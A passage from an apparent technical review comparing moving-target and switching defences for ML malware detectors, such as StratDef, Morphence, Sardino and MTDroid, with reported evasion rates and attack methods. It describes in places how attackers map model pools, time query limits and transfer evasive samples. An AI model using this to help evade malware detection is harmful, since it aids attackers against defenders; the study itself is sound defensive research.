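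Rashid and Such note that adding models can give transferred attacks more chances to succeed, but that relying on few models makes it easier for an attacker to work out how the defence is configured. The equal-probability schedule is the least predictable of the three, but it did worst against the attacks they tested.

The rank-based schedule looks like the better compromise on this evidence, since it spreads the work over five models and was about as accurate as the game schedule against the strong attacker. A defender who prefers the game schedule could limit each model's share to, for example, half of all files and solve the game again. The rise in the worst evasion rate would show how much protection is lost by adding variety. Ryan and colleagues would also replace the models regularly.

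### Preparing for the wrong threat

In these tests, StratDef used the schedule designed for the attacker and intensity it faced. A real defender usually won't know either, and would have to rely on StratDef's default schedule, which is designed for the strong attacker at an intensity of 1.

The results for single models show roughly how much this default would reduce performance on unaltered files. With the Best rule and the game schedule on DREBIN, the default means using the hardened tree almost all the time. At an intensity of 0, StratDef would instead use the random forest from the earlier table. The error rates below are derived from the published accuracy, F1 and false positive figures for unaltered files.

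| | Random forest, 25% adversarial training | Decision tree, 10% adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 89.0% |
| False positive rate | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| Unaltered malware missed | about 1% | about 13% |

On the mail service with 1,000 malicious files among a million attachments, the tree would wrongly flag about 93,000 harmless files and miss about 130 ordinary malware files, compared with about ten missed by the forest. If adversarial files are rare, the default could therefore let through more malware than the forest would.

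Even the forest's false positive rate is far too high for a mail service. These rates are also imprecise because they appear to come from only about 260 benign files. The forest wrongly flagged about 16 of them and the tree about 24.

### Speed and memory

StratDef took about as long per file as a single model, because it runs only one model on each file. On DREBIN, it was faster on average than the random forest with 25% adversarial training. Voting took considerably longer because it has to wait for every model to finish.

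Voting also used the most memory. One model in the SLEIPNIR Variety pool needed more than 700 megabytes by itself. StratDef saves memory partly by loading only the models that its current schedule might use, which leaves out most of the pool. A schedule that used every model would need them all loaded.

### Universal and black-box attacks

The universal attacker, who applies the same changes to many malware samples, had 1,541 adversarial examples for DREBIN and 2,217 for SLEIPNIR. These hardly affected StratDef, but they also failed against most other defences. Only ordinary or weakly defended neural networks and support vector machines did badly, with accuracy below about 30%.

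On average, universal changes were almost as evasive as the full collection of examples. The strong attacker probably did better than the universal attacker because it favoured the most evasive sets, while the universal attacker used whatever examples were available.

In the black-box test, the attacker had no training data. They submitted equal numbers of benign and malicious files to StratDef, trained a neural network on its predictions and used that network to make adversarial examples. On DREBIN, about 16% of roughly 1,000 attempts evaded StratDef on average, and 19% in the worst case. Both rates were lower than those of the other defences tested. The attacks generally improved as the attacker collected more predictions.

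On SLEIPNIR, fewer than 1% of attempts evaded StratDef, while more than 25% evaded the weaker decision trees. Rashid and Such note that StratDef did slightly worse than some other defences there because its schedule included a decision tree.

They suggest that switching makes the detector harder to copy, but how much harder must depend on the schedule. When one tree handles 98.55% of files, StratDef's answers differ from that tree's at most 1.45% of the time on average, which would barely affect the training of a substitute model. In that configuration, the attacker more plausibly struggled because attacks built on a neural network transfer poorly to a decision tree. A better test would compare StratDef with its most-used model and give the attacker several types of substitute.

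The 16% rate also can't be compared directly with the strong attacker's 47.4%, because the black-box rate covers all attempts, while the strong attacker's test set is weighted towards examples that had already proved evasive.

### Testing on familiar attacks

Rashid and Such used the same adversarial examples to design StratDef and to test it, and they also used some of them to train the hardened models. The overlap with training probably explains little of the result, since even the DREBIN models trained on the most adversarial examples used only 278 of the 4,608. The larger problem is that the examples at every stage came from the same attack methods and the same four substitute models.

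The black-box test used new examples made on a new substitute, but with attack methods that had already helped to build the defence. Rashid and Such present it as a test against an unknown attacker, which is only partly true. They could have left some attack methods out of training and selection and used them only in the final test. (In their later study, Rashid and Such achieved evasion rates above 90% in some cases by designing attacks with switching defences in mind.)

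A recent study of Windows malware shows how badly protection against familiar attacks can fail to carry over to others. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA, a neural network whose owner retrains it every month to keep up with new malware. It represents each program as an image, and they attacked it in two ways:

- **The pixel attack** knows the whole model and slightly changes the pixels of the image. It doesn't produce a working program.
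- **The program attack**, MalGuise, alters the program itself while preserving its behaviour, guided by the detector's scores.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of the detector on each kind of attack. The table shows averages over five monthly updates and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The evasion rates cover only malware that all nine versions in the study caught before it was altered, which makes the comparison fairer.

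| Version of the detector | Evasion, pixel attack | Evasion, program attack | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on pixel attacks | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained on altered versions of recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained on altered versions of recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on the program attack gave no protection against the pixel attack. Training on pixel attacks didn't reliably help against the program attack either. The version in the table did slightly better than the undefended detector, but some others trained on pixel attacks did worse, and results varied a lot from month to month.

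Protection didn't reliably carry over even to stronger versions of the same attack. One model trained on small pixel changes missed only 3.2% of malware altered by that amount, but it missed 75.9% when the attacker could change each pixel by four times as much.

The versions also differed in accuracy on unaltered samples and in preparation time. The last version in the table had the lowest evasion rate under the program attack, but it missed more than two thirds of unaltered malware. It also took 18.4 hours to prepare for each monthly update, compared with 0.76 hours for the version trained only on recent malware.

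A defender who scored these versions against only one of the attacks would choose a different version depending on the attack, and would badly misjudge at least one of the two threats. StratDef's selection process has the same weakness, although its candidates are more varied and some don't rely on adversarial training. On both of its datasets, a decision tree with random feature nullification was at least as robust as the best adversarially trained model.

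Li and colleagues suggest combining a specialist for each attack and flagging a file if either one detects it (veto voting). They haven't tested this, but their results show why it might work better than switching. Suppose a defender uses the second and third versions in the table. Picking one at random for each file would give an evasion rate of about 56% under the pixel attack, halfway between their individual rates of 12.1% and 100%. With veto voting, the attacker would have to fool both, so no more than about 12% of files should get through. The defender would have to run both models on every file and accept more false alarms.

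## Morphence and MTDroid: replacing the models over time

StratDef's pool stays the same after deployment, so an attacker can study it for as long as they like. Other defences regularly replace their models so that what an attacker learns goes out of date. Ryan and colleagues found only four such systems among 122 relevant papers. Three of them (Morphence, DeepMTD and Sardino) classify images, and the fourth, MTDroid, detects Android malware.

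### How an attacker can learn a fixed pool

Random switching hides which model gave a particular answer, but an attacker can often infer how each model labels a file by submitting it many times. Suppose a pool randomly uses detector A for 70% of submissions and detector B for 30%. If an attacker keeps resubmitting the same file, the pool will label it malware every time, about 70% of the time, about 30% of the time or never. A share near 70% means that A detects the file and B misses it. Twenty submissions are enough to tell 70% from 30% about 95% of the time. The attacker can then train a separate substitute model for each detector and look for changes that evade both.

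An even split would stop the attacker from telling A and B apart this way, but they would still learn which files get past both. Amich and Eshete (2021) note in *Morphence* that any pool has a finite number of models, so an attacker with enough time can map them all. They considered refusing to answer suspicious users but expected this to block too many legitimate ones, so they chose to replace the whole pool after a set number of queries.

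### Morphence: noisy copies of one network

Morphence starts with one accurate neural network, the base model, and makes a pool of copies from it:

1. It adds random noise to the base model's weights, which moves the decision boundary. Each copy gets different noise.
2. It retrains each copy on its own version of the training images, for example with the images rotated or shifted. If a copy is still much less accurate than the base model, Morphence starts it again with less noise.
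3. It adversarially trains some of the copies against several attacks. The others stay as accurate as possible on unaltered images.

Morphence then runs every copy on each image and returns the prediction with the highest confidence. Amich and Eshete expect the hardened copies to be more confident on altered images and the ordinary copies on unaltered ones. While one pool is in use, Morphence prepares others in the background.

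Morphence therefore doesn't switch at random, and the same image always gets the same answer until the pool changes. Choosing the most confident copy also makes an attack easier than a majority vote would, because the attacker only has to make one copy more confident in the wrong answer than any other copy is in the right one. If nine copies are 90% sure that a file is malware and the tenth is 95% sure that it is benign, Morphence would answer "benign".

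*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) changed how the system chooses a copy. It measures how far each input lies from the training data and sends unusual inputs only to the hardened copies. In the paper's example, a suitable threshold would treat 5% to 15% of unaltered images as unusual. The share could be much higher for malware detectors because, as Herzog and colleagues found, new apps often contain features that the training data lacked.

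### What the Morphence tests measured

Amich and Eshete tested pools of ten copies on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with a new pool after every 1,000 images. The table shows accuracy for the undefended base model, a single adversarially trained network and Morphence. Morphence had five hardened copies for digits and nine for photographs. (With eight hardened copies, the results for photographs were similar.)

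| Attack | Digits: undefended | Digits: hardened | Digits: Morphence | Photographs: undefended | Photographs: hardened | Photographs: Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 97.2% | 99.0% | 83.6% | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| One-step, white-box | 10.0% | 42.4% | 71.4% | 20.0% | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Smallest change, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| Query attack | 29.0% | 59.4% | 97.8% | 39.0% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
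| One-step, from a substitute | 40.3% | 72.8% | 74.1% | 17.0% | 39.3% | 40.8% |
| Smallest change, from a substitute | 97.0% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 51.4% | 54.7% | 55.0% |

The largest improvement is against the white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that works, but this comparison favours Morphence. The attacker apparently had direct access to each single network, whereas the attacks on Morphence used only the base model and had to transfer to its copies. The smallest change that works barely crosses the base model's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary is enough to defeat the attack. When the same attack used a substitute model, even the undefended digit network classified 97% of the adversarial examples correctly.

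The last two rows give a fairer comparison, because the attacker had to use a substitute model against all three. Morphence was only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the single hardened network, but it avoided most of that network's loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

Adversarial training also seems to have provided most of the protection against the white-box one-step attack. In a separate test with four copies and no adversarial training, accuracy on digits was only about 18%, compared with 10% for the undefended network.

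The published settings for the query attack imply about 1,280 queries for each image, which is more than the 1,000 that should trigger a new pool. The attack's queries therefore can't all have counted towards the limit, so the result doesn't show what happens when the pool changes partway through an attack.

### Transfer between copies and between pools

Amich and Eshete also measured how often an adversarial example that fooled one copy fooled another. The table shows the average for pools of four copies without adversarial training.

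| | Digits, one-step attack | Digits, query attack | Photographs, one-step attack | Photographs, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All copies retrained on the same data | 88% | 52% | 95% | 84% |
| Each copy retrained on differently transformed data | 80% | 40% | 86% | 78% |

Using different data reduced transfer by 6 to 12 percentage points, but most examples from the one-step attack still transferred. The transfer rates are slightly too high because they count images that a copy would have mislabelled without any attack. This matters more for photographs, where the base model mislabels about 16% of unaltered images.

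Adversarially training some of the copies reduced transfer further. Transfer was lowest with two of the four copies trained this way for digits and three for photographs, and it rose again when all four were. Training every model this way can therefore make a pool less varied. Adding more noise to the weights also tended to reduce transfer, but too much made the copies inaccurate.

To test the effect of replacing the pool, Amich and Eshete ran the query attack on one pool and tried the resulting adversarial examples on the next four pools. About 87% of the successful digit examples stopped working, but only 21% of the successful photographs did. The digit figure probably comes from few images, because the query attack rarely fooled Morphence on digits.

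Attacks continued to transfer because Morphence made every pool from the same base model in the same way. As Amich and Eshete argue, an attacker who knows the method still can't reproduce the exact pool, but the attacks on Gmail's file-type classifier showed that an attacker may only need to sample enough similar models. An attacker with the base model could make their own noisy copies and look for changes that fool most of them.

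Replacing the pool therefore helps mainly against attackers who learn from its answers or reuse successful samples. A grey-box attacker who prepares malware entirely on substitutes has learned nothing about the current pool, so replacing it with another made in the same way doesn't change that attacker's average chance of success.

### DeepMTD and Sardino: from 45 minutes to milliseconds

Faster replacement gives an attacker less time to study each pool. DeepMTD, which recognises road signs, came before Morphence. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how a car could train its own networks after leaving the factory, so that stealing the factory's model wouldn't reveal the networks the car uses.

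Like Morphence, DeepMTD copies a base model, adds noise to the copies' weights and retrains them, but it doesn't use adversarial training. If the copies disagree about a sign, the system treats the image as suspicious and either asks a person or takes a majority vote. Running the copies one at a time and stopping once the result is clear makes classification up to five times faster.

Training 20 road-sign networks takes about 45 minutes on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots. DeepMTD therefore has to wait until the car is idle to train them, and the car has to store the training data. According to Ryan and colleagues, retraining noisy copies is faster than training new networks from scratch but detects fewer attacks.

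*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022), a later system from the same research group, avoids retraining by generating new networks with a HyperNet, a neural network trained to turn random numbers into the weights of another network. The HyperNet generates a road-sign network in about 0.1 milliseconds, roughly 1.35 million times faster than DeepMTD, so Sardino can use a new set of networks for every video frame. It adjusts the number of networks to the computing time available and flags an image if too few of them agree.

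The HyperNet trains to minimise

classification loss + exp(−*V*)

where *V* is the average variance of the weights it generates. The first term makes the networks accurate, and the second makes their weights differ. A separate attack network trains at the same time to alter images so that they fool the generated networks, while the HyperNet learns to resist it.

But different weights don't guarantee different weaknesses. Reordering the neurons in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. A term that measured how often attacks transfer would match the defender's aim more closely.

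Song and colleagues found that an attacker who had stolen a fixed set of networks could defeat it up to 52% of the time. Replacing the networks for every frame makes stealing the current set almost useless. But the HyperNet that generates them stays the same, so an attacker who stole it could produce thousands of networks and build attacks that fool most of them.

Sardino also uses its new networks without checking their accuracy. Checking 100 networks took 7.2 seconds, far too long to do between video frames. Ryan and colleagues report that individual networks were right between 94.6% and 96.9% of the time. With about 50 networks voting, accuracy passed the 96.6% of an established road-sign classifier.

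A malware detector would need such checks because a small rise in false positives can make it unusable. The defender could run them in advance, so users wouldn't have to wait. At the rate for road-sign networks, 100 every 7.2 seconds, a defender could check 50,000 in an hour and keep only the accurate ones. Malware classifiers might take more or less time to check.

Another way to avoid training many models is to combine the same ones in different ways. For example, ten trained models can form 252 groups of five. *Combinatorial Boosting of Classifiers for Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (2021) reports that recombining models raised a network intrusion detector's accuracy under attack from 0% to between 90% and 95%. However, a sample that fools all ten models also fools every group, so the 252 groups provide much less variety than 252 separately trained models would.

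### MTDroid: a refreshed ensemble for Android malware

Morphence's method doesn't carry over directly to malware. Rotating a photograph leaves its label unchanged, but an app's features can't be transformed as simply. Adding noise to weights also doesn't work for decision trees, which have no weights. Rashid and Such later tested both Morphence and DeepMTD on malware. *MTDroid* (2024), by Zhou and colleagues, describes a system for Android that gets its variety from different types of model and different training data.

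According to Ryan and colleagues, MTDroid builds its ensemble as follows:

1. It trains seven types of model on different subsets of the apps: three kinds of neural network, a support vector machine, a decision tree, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier.
2. It makes several variants of each model. For each variant, it takes a random batch of apps, alters half of the malware in it and adds the altered apps to the training data.
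3. It ranks the variants of each type by F1 on a test set. It keeps the best ones, with at least one of every type, and discards the rest.
4. The selected models all classify each app, and the majority decides.
5. After a certain number of queries or too many failures, MTDroid mixes new apps into its data, divides it into new subsets and retrains the basic models in the background.

Ten variants of each type would give the system 70 candidates to choose from. Keeping every type resembles StratDef's Variety rule, but MTDroid also varies the training data. McFadden and colleagues' results suggest that both measures should help, though not enough to stop most determined attackers.

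Zhou and colleagues tested MTDroid on apps from DREBIN, AndroZoo and CICMalDroid 2020, another Android collection. MTDroid outperformed the best existing methods on all three and became more robust to a wide range of attacks. In tests with one to ten variants of each type, more variants increased robustness but reduced accuracy on unaltered apps.

Selecting variants by F1 could work against the adversarial training. Hardened variants are often less accurate on unaltered apps, so if the test set contains few altered apps, F1 will favour the variants that the training changed least. A defender could avoid this by scoring candidates on both kinds of app and setting a limit on false positives.

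The way the apps were labelled may make MTDroid look more accurate than it would be in use. An app counted as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and benign if none did. Apps flagged by one to four scanners fit neither group and are likely to be among the hardest to classify. Ryan and colleagues add that it is unclear whether anyone checked that the altered malware still worked.

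MTDroid is a voting ensemble whose models stay fixed between refreshes, so it is open to query attacks such as EvadeDroid, which needed only a few queries per app against Li and Li's ensemble. Unless MTDroid is much harder to attack than that ensemble, refreshing it after hundreds of queries would come too late to stop the first successful samples, though it might stop the attacker from using them for long.

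### Deciding when to refresh

The four systems use different triggers for replacing their models.

| System | When it replaces its models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Morphence | After a set number of queries | Retraining a whole pool |
| DeepMTD | When the device is idle | About 45 minutes for 20 models |
| Sardino | For every video frame | No accuracy check on the new models |
| MTDroid | After many queries or too many failures | Retraining seven types of model and their variants |

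A limit on queries creates a problem if an attacker can send them faster than the defender can train new models. Amich and Eshete set Morphence's limit at about

*Q* = *T*ₙ / (*K* × *T*_q)

where *T*ₙ is the time needed to make a pool, *K* is the number of pools in reserve and *T*_q is the time needed to answer a query. If a pool takes an hour to make, a query takes 0.01 seconds and there are five pools in reserve, the limit is 72,000 queries.

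Under a constant flood of queries, Morphence would use up those five pools in an hour while making only one more. With one pool in reserve, the limit would rise to 360,000, so each pool would stay in use five times as long. The reserve therefore helps only against short bursts. Ryan and colleagues warn that a flood could delay new pools long enough to effectively disable the defence.

They suggest replacing models one at a time or generating them as quickly as Sardino does. A mail service could also limit queries from each account and train new models on separate machines, so that a flood of queries doesn't slow training. These measures are harder to apply on a phone or a household device, where the attacker may own the hardware and control how often it runs the detector.

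The limit also counts queries from all users, so an attacker on a busy service gets fewer queries before the pool is replaced. If an attacker sends one query in every 1,000, a pool with a limit of 72,000 answers only 72 of theirs. But McFadden and colleagues' attack averaged 7.4 queries per sample, so 72 queries could be enough for about ten samples.

MTDroid's other trigger, too many failures, is difficult to use because the defender doesn't know which malware the detector has missed. Ryan and colleagues doubt that it would work outside a test. The defender could send a random sample of files labelled benign to a slower, more thorough scanner. Suppose 1,000 of a million files are malicious and the detector misses 60. Checking 1% of the files labelled benign would find fewer than one of the 60 on average. If a new attack raised the number missed to 600, the check would find about six. The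 defender could notice a large campaign, but would almost certainly miss an attack on one company.

Disagreement between models could give an earlier warning, as it does in DeepMTD and Sardino. A defender could also keep a private set of altered malware and regularly test the current models on it. Neither method would reveal a new attack that fools nearly all the models, so a defender should still replace the models periodically, even when nothing seems wrong.

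New apps also arrive without reliable labels. If MTDroid used its own predictions as labels, malware that had evaded it would enter the training data as benign. The next set of models would learn to accept similar malware, and an attacker could exploit this. Waiting for several antivirus scanners to agree would reduce the risk but keep the newest malware out of the training data for longer. Until the labels are settled, a defender could train new models on older apps with different random choices.

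### Does newer training data help?

Malware and ordinary apps change over time, which researchers call concept drift. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) reports that drift was widespread and significantly affected performance across nine learning algorithms and several kinds of features. Refreshing the pool helps with drift because the defender can train the new models on recent apps.

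Most of the designs that replace their models don't train the replacements on new data. Morphence and DeepMTD reuse their original training data, and Sardino generates new networks from a fixed HyperNet. This may be acceptable for road signs, which rarely change, but a malware detector that keeps generating models from old data will become less accurate however often it replaces them.

In McFadden and colleagues' tests, a different training year didn't reduce the transfer of finished samples, but the learned attack did worse on malware from the detector's own training year. Newer training data may therefore make a detector harder to evade, and should help it recognise new malware, even if it doesn't make the detector much less similar to an attacker's substitute.

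Keeping the data current also increases the resources each refresh needs. Sun, Daoudi and colleagues (2024) describe retraining on the complete history of malware as a common approach with significant drawbacks. Hardening the new models takes further resources, as it did for Li and colleagues' monthly updates.

Some systems save time by retraining only when they detect drift. *M2FD* (2025) describes a mobile malware detector that learns from users' devices while preserving their privacy. Its drift detection made retraining up to 84% less frequent, and the detector was right 85% of the time.

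This trigger suits a defender who mainly cares about accuracy, but it can leave a pool exposed. If malware changes little for six months, a drift detector may not trigger retraining, which gives an attacker six months to study the same models. An attacker may also need only a few altered samples, too few to register as drift.

A defender could use separate schedules for the two problems. They could retrain a base model or HyperNet on recent, reliably labelled apps whenever accuracy begins to fall, and generate new detectors from it much more often. Ryan and colleagues similarly suggest that small connected devices could occasionally receive an updated base model and generate their own detectors without storing any training data. Each device would then run a different model, so an attacker who bought one wouldn't have an exact copy of the detectors on the others. The benefit would still depend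 on how often attacks transfer between models made from the same base.

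## Switching defences tested against attackers who expect them

Most results so far come from the defences' own designers, who usually tested them with attacks meant for single models. In 2023, Rashid and Such tested four switching defences (DeepMTD, Morphence, MTDeep and StratDef) with attacks that account for switching. They also tested majority voting, veto voting and a single adversarially trained neural network. The attacks evaded most of these defences, and the switching defences often did no better than the single network. A later revision of the study has the same evasion rates but different wording in its recommendations.

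### How the tests worked

Rashid and Such trained every defence on balanced sets of files from DREBIN, SLEIPNIR and AndroZoo, then attacked it with 229 to 234 malware samples from each. DeepMTD had 20 neural networks, MTDeep had five, and Morphence had four, which it replaced after 1,000 queries. They ran StratDef with its Variety rule and game schedule, assuming a strong attacker and an attack intensity of 1. Both voting ensembles used the same models as StratDef, which helps separate the effect of switching from that of the models.

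The grey-box attacker had the detector's training data, unlike the black-box attacker. Neither knew whether the detector switched between models, but both prepared for the possibility. For transfer attacks, they trained four substitute models from different families and sent an altered sample to the real detector only if it fooled at least three of them. Rashid and Such compared this approach with older methods that use one or more neural networks as substitutes.

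In the query attacks, the attacker added features from benign programs to the malware until the detector labelled it benign, making at most 500 queries. The black-box attacker chose features at random, and the grey-box attacker started with those most common in benign programs.

All the attacks altered feature vectors, not real files. In a later paper, Rashid and Such cite earlier work in which more than 60% of samples altered under similar rules still ran as expected. Some of the evasions below may therefore not work as real malware.

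### Transfer attacks and query attacks

The table shows average and highest evasion rates. The transfer averages include the older methods.

| Attack | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer, average | 56% | 12.9% | 50.3% |
| Black-box transfer, highest | 96.3% | 42.3% | 96.1% |
| Black-box query, average | 72% | 69% | 90.3% |
| Black-box query, highest | 99% | 91% | 100% |
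| Grey-box query, average | 84.6% | 91% | 79.6% |
| Grey-box query, highest | 99% | 94% | 100% |

The denominator for the transfer rates includes only samples that had already fooled the attacker's substitutes. Query attacks don't use substitutes, so the denominator for their rates is presumably all the malware the attacker started with. If so, the table understates the advantage of query attacks over transfer attacks.

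The denominator of the evasion rate also affects how much the varied substitutes seem to help. Against most defences on the Android data, they raised the rate from about 50% to at least 65%. But discarding samples that fool only one or two substitutes raises it even if no more malware gets through. The method reduces failed attempts, which matters to an attacker who wants to avoid attention, but it's less clear how much more malware it gets past the detector.

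The largest gap between transfer and query attacks was on SLEIPNIR, where the attacker could only add features. Rashid and Such built the transfer attacks with general methods that ignore the limits on changing programs, then rounded the results to zeros and ones and reversed any forbidden changes. The surviving samples still fooled a substitute model, but perhaps only narrowly. The query attack made only permitted changes and could continue until it succeeded. The low transfer rates on SLEIPNIR may therefore be due more to weak attacks than to strong defences.

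Fewer than 1% of the black-box transfer samples evaded StratDef on AndroZoo, but the black-box query attack succeeded clearly more often. StratDef resisted the query attack better on DREBIN, where it and veto voting each limited evasion to about 20%.

Most defences failed within about 100 queries on the Android data and 150 on SLEIPNIR. Adding or removing a whole feature has a large effect on a model, so these attacks need fewer queries than attacks on images often do. McFadden and colleagues' newer attack needed even fewer.

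Rashid and Such say that the grey-box query attack raised evasion by about 20% on average. In their published averages, evasion rose by 13 percentage points on DREBIN and 22 on SLEIPNIR, but fell by 11 on AndroZoo. They may have averaged the two attacks over different query limits.

Having the training data didn't consistently help with transfer attacks either, possibly because substitutes trained on the detector's answers copied its particular mistakes better than substitutes trained on the original labels. The black-box attacker also needed very few of those answers. On the Android data, evasion was about 40% with answers for only a couple of files, and on AndroZoo it passed 80% against most of the switching defences with answers for about 100. Substitutes trained on two files can't closely resemble the detector, so this supports the earlier evidence that much of the shared weakness comes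 from the data.

### Does the same sample work again?

A sample that evades a switching defence once may fail the next time. To measure this, Rashid and Such submitted each successful sample 100 times and calculated its repeat evasion rate, the share of those attempts that evaded the detector. The average was 100% for every defence except StratDef, whose results were as follows:

| Attack on StratDef | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
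|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer | 95% | 53% | 65.4% |
| Black-box query | 100% | 53.9% | 53.5% |

On DREBIN, switching gave almost no protection against reused adversarial samples. The query attack evaded StratDef only about 20% of the time, but the samples that succeeded evaded it again every time they were reused. They must have evaded every model StratDef was using, so its resistance came from the models and not from switching between them.

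This also explains how StratDef could resist the attack much better than majority voting over the same pool. The game schedule can rely on the most robust models, whereas majority voting weights every model's vote equally.

On the other two datasets, switching made successful samples less reliable. But an attacker who makes three attempts, each with a 53% chance of success, still succeeds at least once about 90% of the time. The 53% is also an average, and samples may differ widely. If some always work and others rarely do, the attacker can find the reliable ones by resubmitting each sample.

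The repeat evasion rate can't measure the benefit of replacing a pool of models. Morphence keeps the same pool for 1,000 queries, so 100 resubmissions of a sample will usually all reach the same pool. Morphence's repeat evasion rate of 100% shows that a sample keeps evading detection until the next replacement, but not whether it still does afterwards.

### Switching defences that didn't switch

Rashid and Such also submitted ordinary files 100 times each to see whether the labels changed. StratDef's labels for the same file varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR. The labels from MTDeep and DeepMTD hardly varied, and these two defences did badly against almost every attack.

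MTDeep behaved like a single model because the solution to its game was always a pure strategy, which used one of its five networks for every file. This is the right schedule when attacks transfer too well for any mixture to help, which is plausible for five neural networks trained on the same data, though Rashid and Such treat it as a design flaw. Forcing MTDeep to switch networks would have made its answers less predictable without necessarily making it harder to evade.

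DeepMTD makes new networks only when the system is idle, and Ryan and colleagues point out that it's unclear how often, if ever, this happened during the tests. Without replacement, DeepMTD is a fixed ensemble, so its results provide little evidence of how well regular replacement would work.

### Finding Morphence's query limit

An attacker who knows when a defence replaces its models can try to finish the attack before then. Rashid and Such tested whether Morphence reveals this timing by submitting the same file 10,000 times. The file received a different label between about 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and again between about 7,000 and 8,000. The second change lasted only about 1,000 queries, so Morphence must replace its models after at most about 1,000 queries.

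Knowing the limit may not have helped the attacker much, because most query attacks needed fewer than 150 queries, and several attacks could fit within the life of one pool. On a busy service, other users' queries would also make the limit harder to measure, and sending the same file thousands of times would be easy to notice.

With a new pool every 1,000 queries, about seven of the ten pools gave this file the same label, so replacing the pool doesn't always change the result. One file isn't enough to estimate how often attacks survive a replacement.

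### Robustness at the cost of false alarms

Veto voting was among the hardest defences to evade. None of the black-box transfer samples got past it on SLEIPNIR, and it resisted query attacks better than most. But it had a much higher false positive rate than most other defences.

Both results probably have the same cause, which is that altered malware and benign files must both get past the model that flags files most readily. Morphence also had low evasion and a raised false positive rate, particularly on SLEIPNIR, where only about 1% of the black-box transfer samples evaded it.

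StratDef had a better balance between evasion and false positives. However, in all these tests, adversarial files made up between 10% and 90% of the inputs, and the rest were split equally between benign programs and unaltered malware. The tests therefore don't show whether any of the defences would have an acceptable false positive rate on a mail service, where nearly every file is benign.

### How fair was the comparison?

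Rashid and Such designed StratDef, one of the four switching defences in the comparison. They configured the other three according to those defences' original papers, but the transfer tests may still have favoured StratDef. The new transfer attacks used the same four types of substitute model, and some of the same attack methods, as the attacks they had used to build StratDef. This overlap may partly explain StratDef's strong results against transfer attacks. If so, it would also help to explain why the query attack did better on AndroZoo.

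Ryan and colleagues object that the study tested the original version of each defence and missed much-improved designs. The study left out Sardino and the Android detector MTDroid. MTDroid dates from 2024, too late for the study's 2023 preprint but not for its later version.

The objection limits what the study shows about replacing models. Morphence was the only defence tested that clearly replaced its models, and most attacks could finish before it made a new pool. A system that replaced its models after every few queries might do better, provided the new models had different weaknesses.

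### Do the results support the recommendations?

The preprint advises against using switching defences that behave statically. The later version instead recommends checking that a defence changes its behaviour in use. This check is sensible because two of the four defences failed it. But the results don't show that changing answers makes a defence robust. Veto voting never changes its answer and was hard to evade, and StratDef resisted query attacks on DREBIN even though samples that evaded it once did so every time.

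Rashid and Such also recommend mixing model families, because they think the defences that did so performed better. They include Morphence among these, but its models are all modified copies of one neural network, which leaves StratDef as the only switching defence with a mixed pool. Majority voting with StratDef's pool gave little protection against query attacks, so mixing families isn't enough by itself.

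The later version adds that having more models didn't make a defence more robust. DeepMTD had 20 models and did worse than Morphence, which had four. This fits the earlier evidence that similar models share weaknesses, but the four defences compared differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pool size.

Another recommendation is that user activity alone shouldn't determine when a defence changes its models, which would make the timing harder for an attacker to predict or control. But Rashid and Such didn't test a defence that replaces its models on a timer. An attacker who needs 100 queries could finish within minutes, so the replacements would have to be frequent as well as independent of user activity.

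They also advise designers to assume that attackers will discover a defence's settings, and the Morphence test supports this advice. One suggested remedy is to switch models at every prediction so that an attacker can't tell when the pool changes, but the varying answers would reveal that the detector is switching.

The results most strongly support the last recommendation, which is to combine switching with a system that can recognise an attack in progress. None of the defences could detect that a series of files came from the same attack, and most eventually let one through.

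### MalProtect: watching the sequence of queries

Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, describe a system that tries to recognise query attacks. It sits in front of a malware detector and compares each new file with the last 10,000 files it received. It pools the files from all users, because an attacker could spread queries over many accounts. MalProtect calculates six scores from four kinds of evidence:

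- **Distance:** how many features differ between the new file and the most similar earlier one.
- **Shared features:** the largest number of features that the new file shares with any earlier one.
- **Number of features:** whether the file has unusually many, compared with the training data and with recent files (two scores).
- **Reconstruction error:** how badly an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, reproduces the file's features. MalProtect compares the error with those for the training data and for recent files (two scores).

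The distance score is

(*d* − *m*) / *d*

where *d* is the average distance between files in the training data and *m* is the distance from the new file to its nearest earlier one. If training files differ in 50 features on average and the new file differs from an earlier one in only five, the score is 0.9. An attacker could lower this score by adding many features at each step. The shared-features score is meant to catch this, because the malware must keep the features it needs to work.

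A small model, either logistic regression or a neural network, uses the six scores to decide whether an attack is under way. Rashid and Such trained it on more than 1,000 examples of simulated activity. If the model detects an attack, MalProtect labels the file malware without passing it to the detector. The attacker sees an ordinary rejection and may not realise that MalProtect is in use.

Rashid and Such tested MalProtect with six detectors, including Morphence, StratDef and both voting ensembles. They compared it with three monitoring methods based on earlier work in other fields. One flags files that differ from an earlier file in fewer than ten features. PRADA checks whether the distances between queries follow a normal distribution, and Stateful Detection measures the average distance to the 50 nearest queries. The table shows evasion rates under the grey-box query attack, averaged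 over the detectors.

| Monitoring | DREBIN | SLEIPNIR | AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 94% | 84% |
| Fewer than ten different features | 71.3% | 43.8% | 57.5% |
| PRADA | 62% | 19.3% | 46.9% |
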